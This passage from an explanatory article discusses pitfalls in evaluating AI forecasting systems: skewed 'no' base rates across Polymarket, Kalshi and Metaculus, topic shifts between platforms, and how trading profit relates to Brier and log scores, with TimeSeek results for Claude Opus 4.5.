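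Changing where the questions come from removes patterns specific to one platform, but on many platforms most questions resolve "no". "Yes" was the answer to 17% of the resolved Polymarket markets in *HINDCAST*, 27% of the Kalshi markets in *TimeSeek* and 33% of the binary questions in Metaculus' spring tournament. A forecaster who always said 25% would score better on all three sets than one who always said 50%.

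Changing the source of questions also changes their topics. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold has personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. A model that does worse after a switch from Polymarket to Manifold may have lost a shortcut, or it may know less about the new topics. Keeping the topics and deadlines as similar as possible when switching sources would help distinguish between these explanations.

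### Trading profit

Paleka and colleagues would ideally test the final version of a forecasting system by having it trade on live markets for profit. Profit is a stricter test than a raw Brier score because a system earns nothing by repeating the market price, or by leaning toward "no" when the price already reflects how often the answer is "no".

Profit measures different things depending on how the system bets. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 55% chance. A forecaster who says 51% and one who says 99% would both buy, and each would earn 5 cents on average from one share. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.249 and 0.441. If they instead buy one share for every point by which their forecast exceeds the price, the forecaster who says 99% buys 49 shares and earns 49 times as much on average as the one who says 51%.

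Betting rewards honest forecasts if the forecaster divides all of the money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the stated probabilities. If the market price is 50% and the forecaster says 51%, the money is multiplied by 1.02 if the event happens and by 0.98 if it doesn't. The logarithm of that factor is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, so over many bets the money grows fastest for someone who reports the true probability. But this also means that, apart from the effects of fees and the difficulty of finding someone to trade with, the profit gives the same information as comparing the forecaster's log score with the market's.

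It makes sense for a benchmark to report profit alongside other measures. Xu and colleagues advise judging forecasts separately from returns. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does this with Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that measures accuracy, calibration and economic value on more than 1,300 resolved events.

You also can't tell from a profit what kind of knowledge produced it. Traders who sold "yes" to anyone who wanted to buy it on Kalshi's single-name markets made millions before fees without studying any of the names. This would stop being profitable if other traders corrected the prices, even if the events stayed as hard to predict.

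A single total can also mix good bets with bad ones. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 points in 303 forecasts. It won 81% of these disagreements when the price was near 50%, but only 20% when the price was below 10% or above 90%. The groups are small (68 and 81 forecasts), and Lee and colleagues don't present this pattern as a tested trading rule. A trader who followed Claude in every disagreement would have lost some of the winnings from the uncertain markets by betting against prices that were nearly always right.
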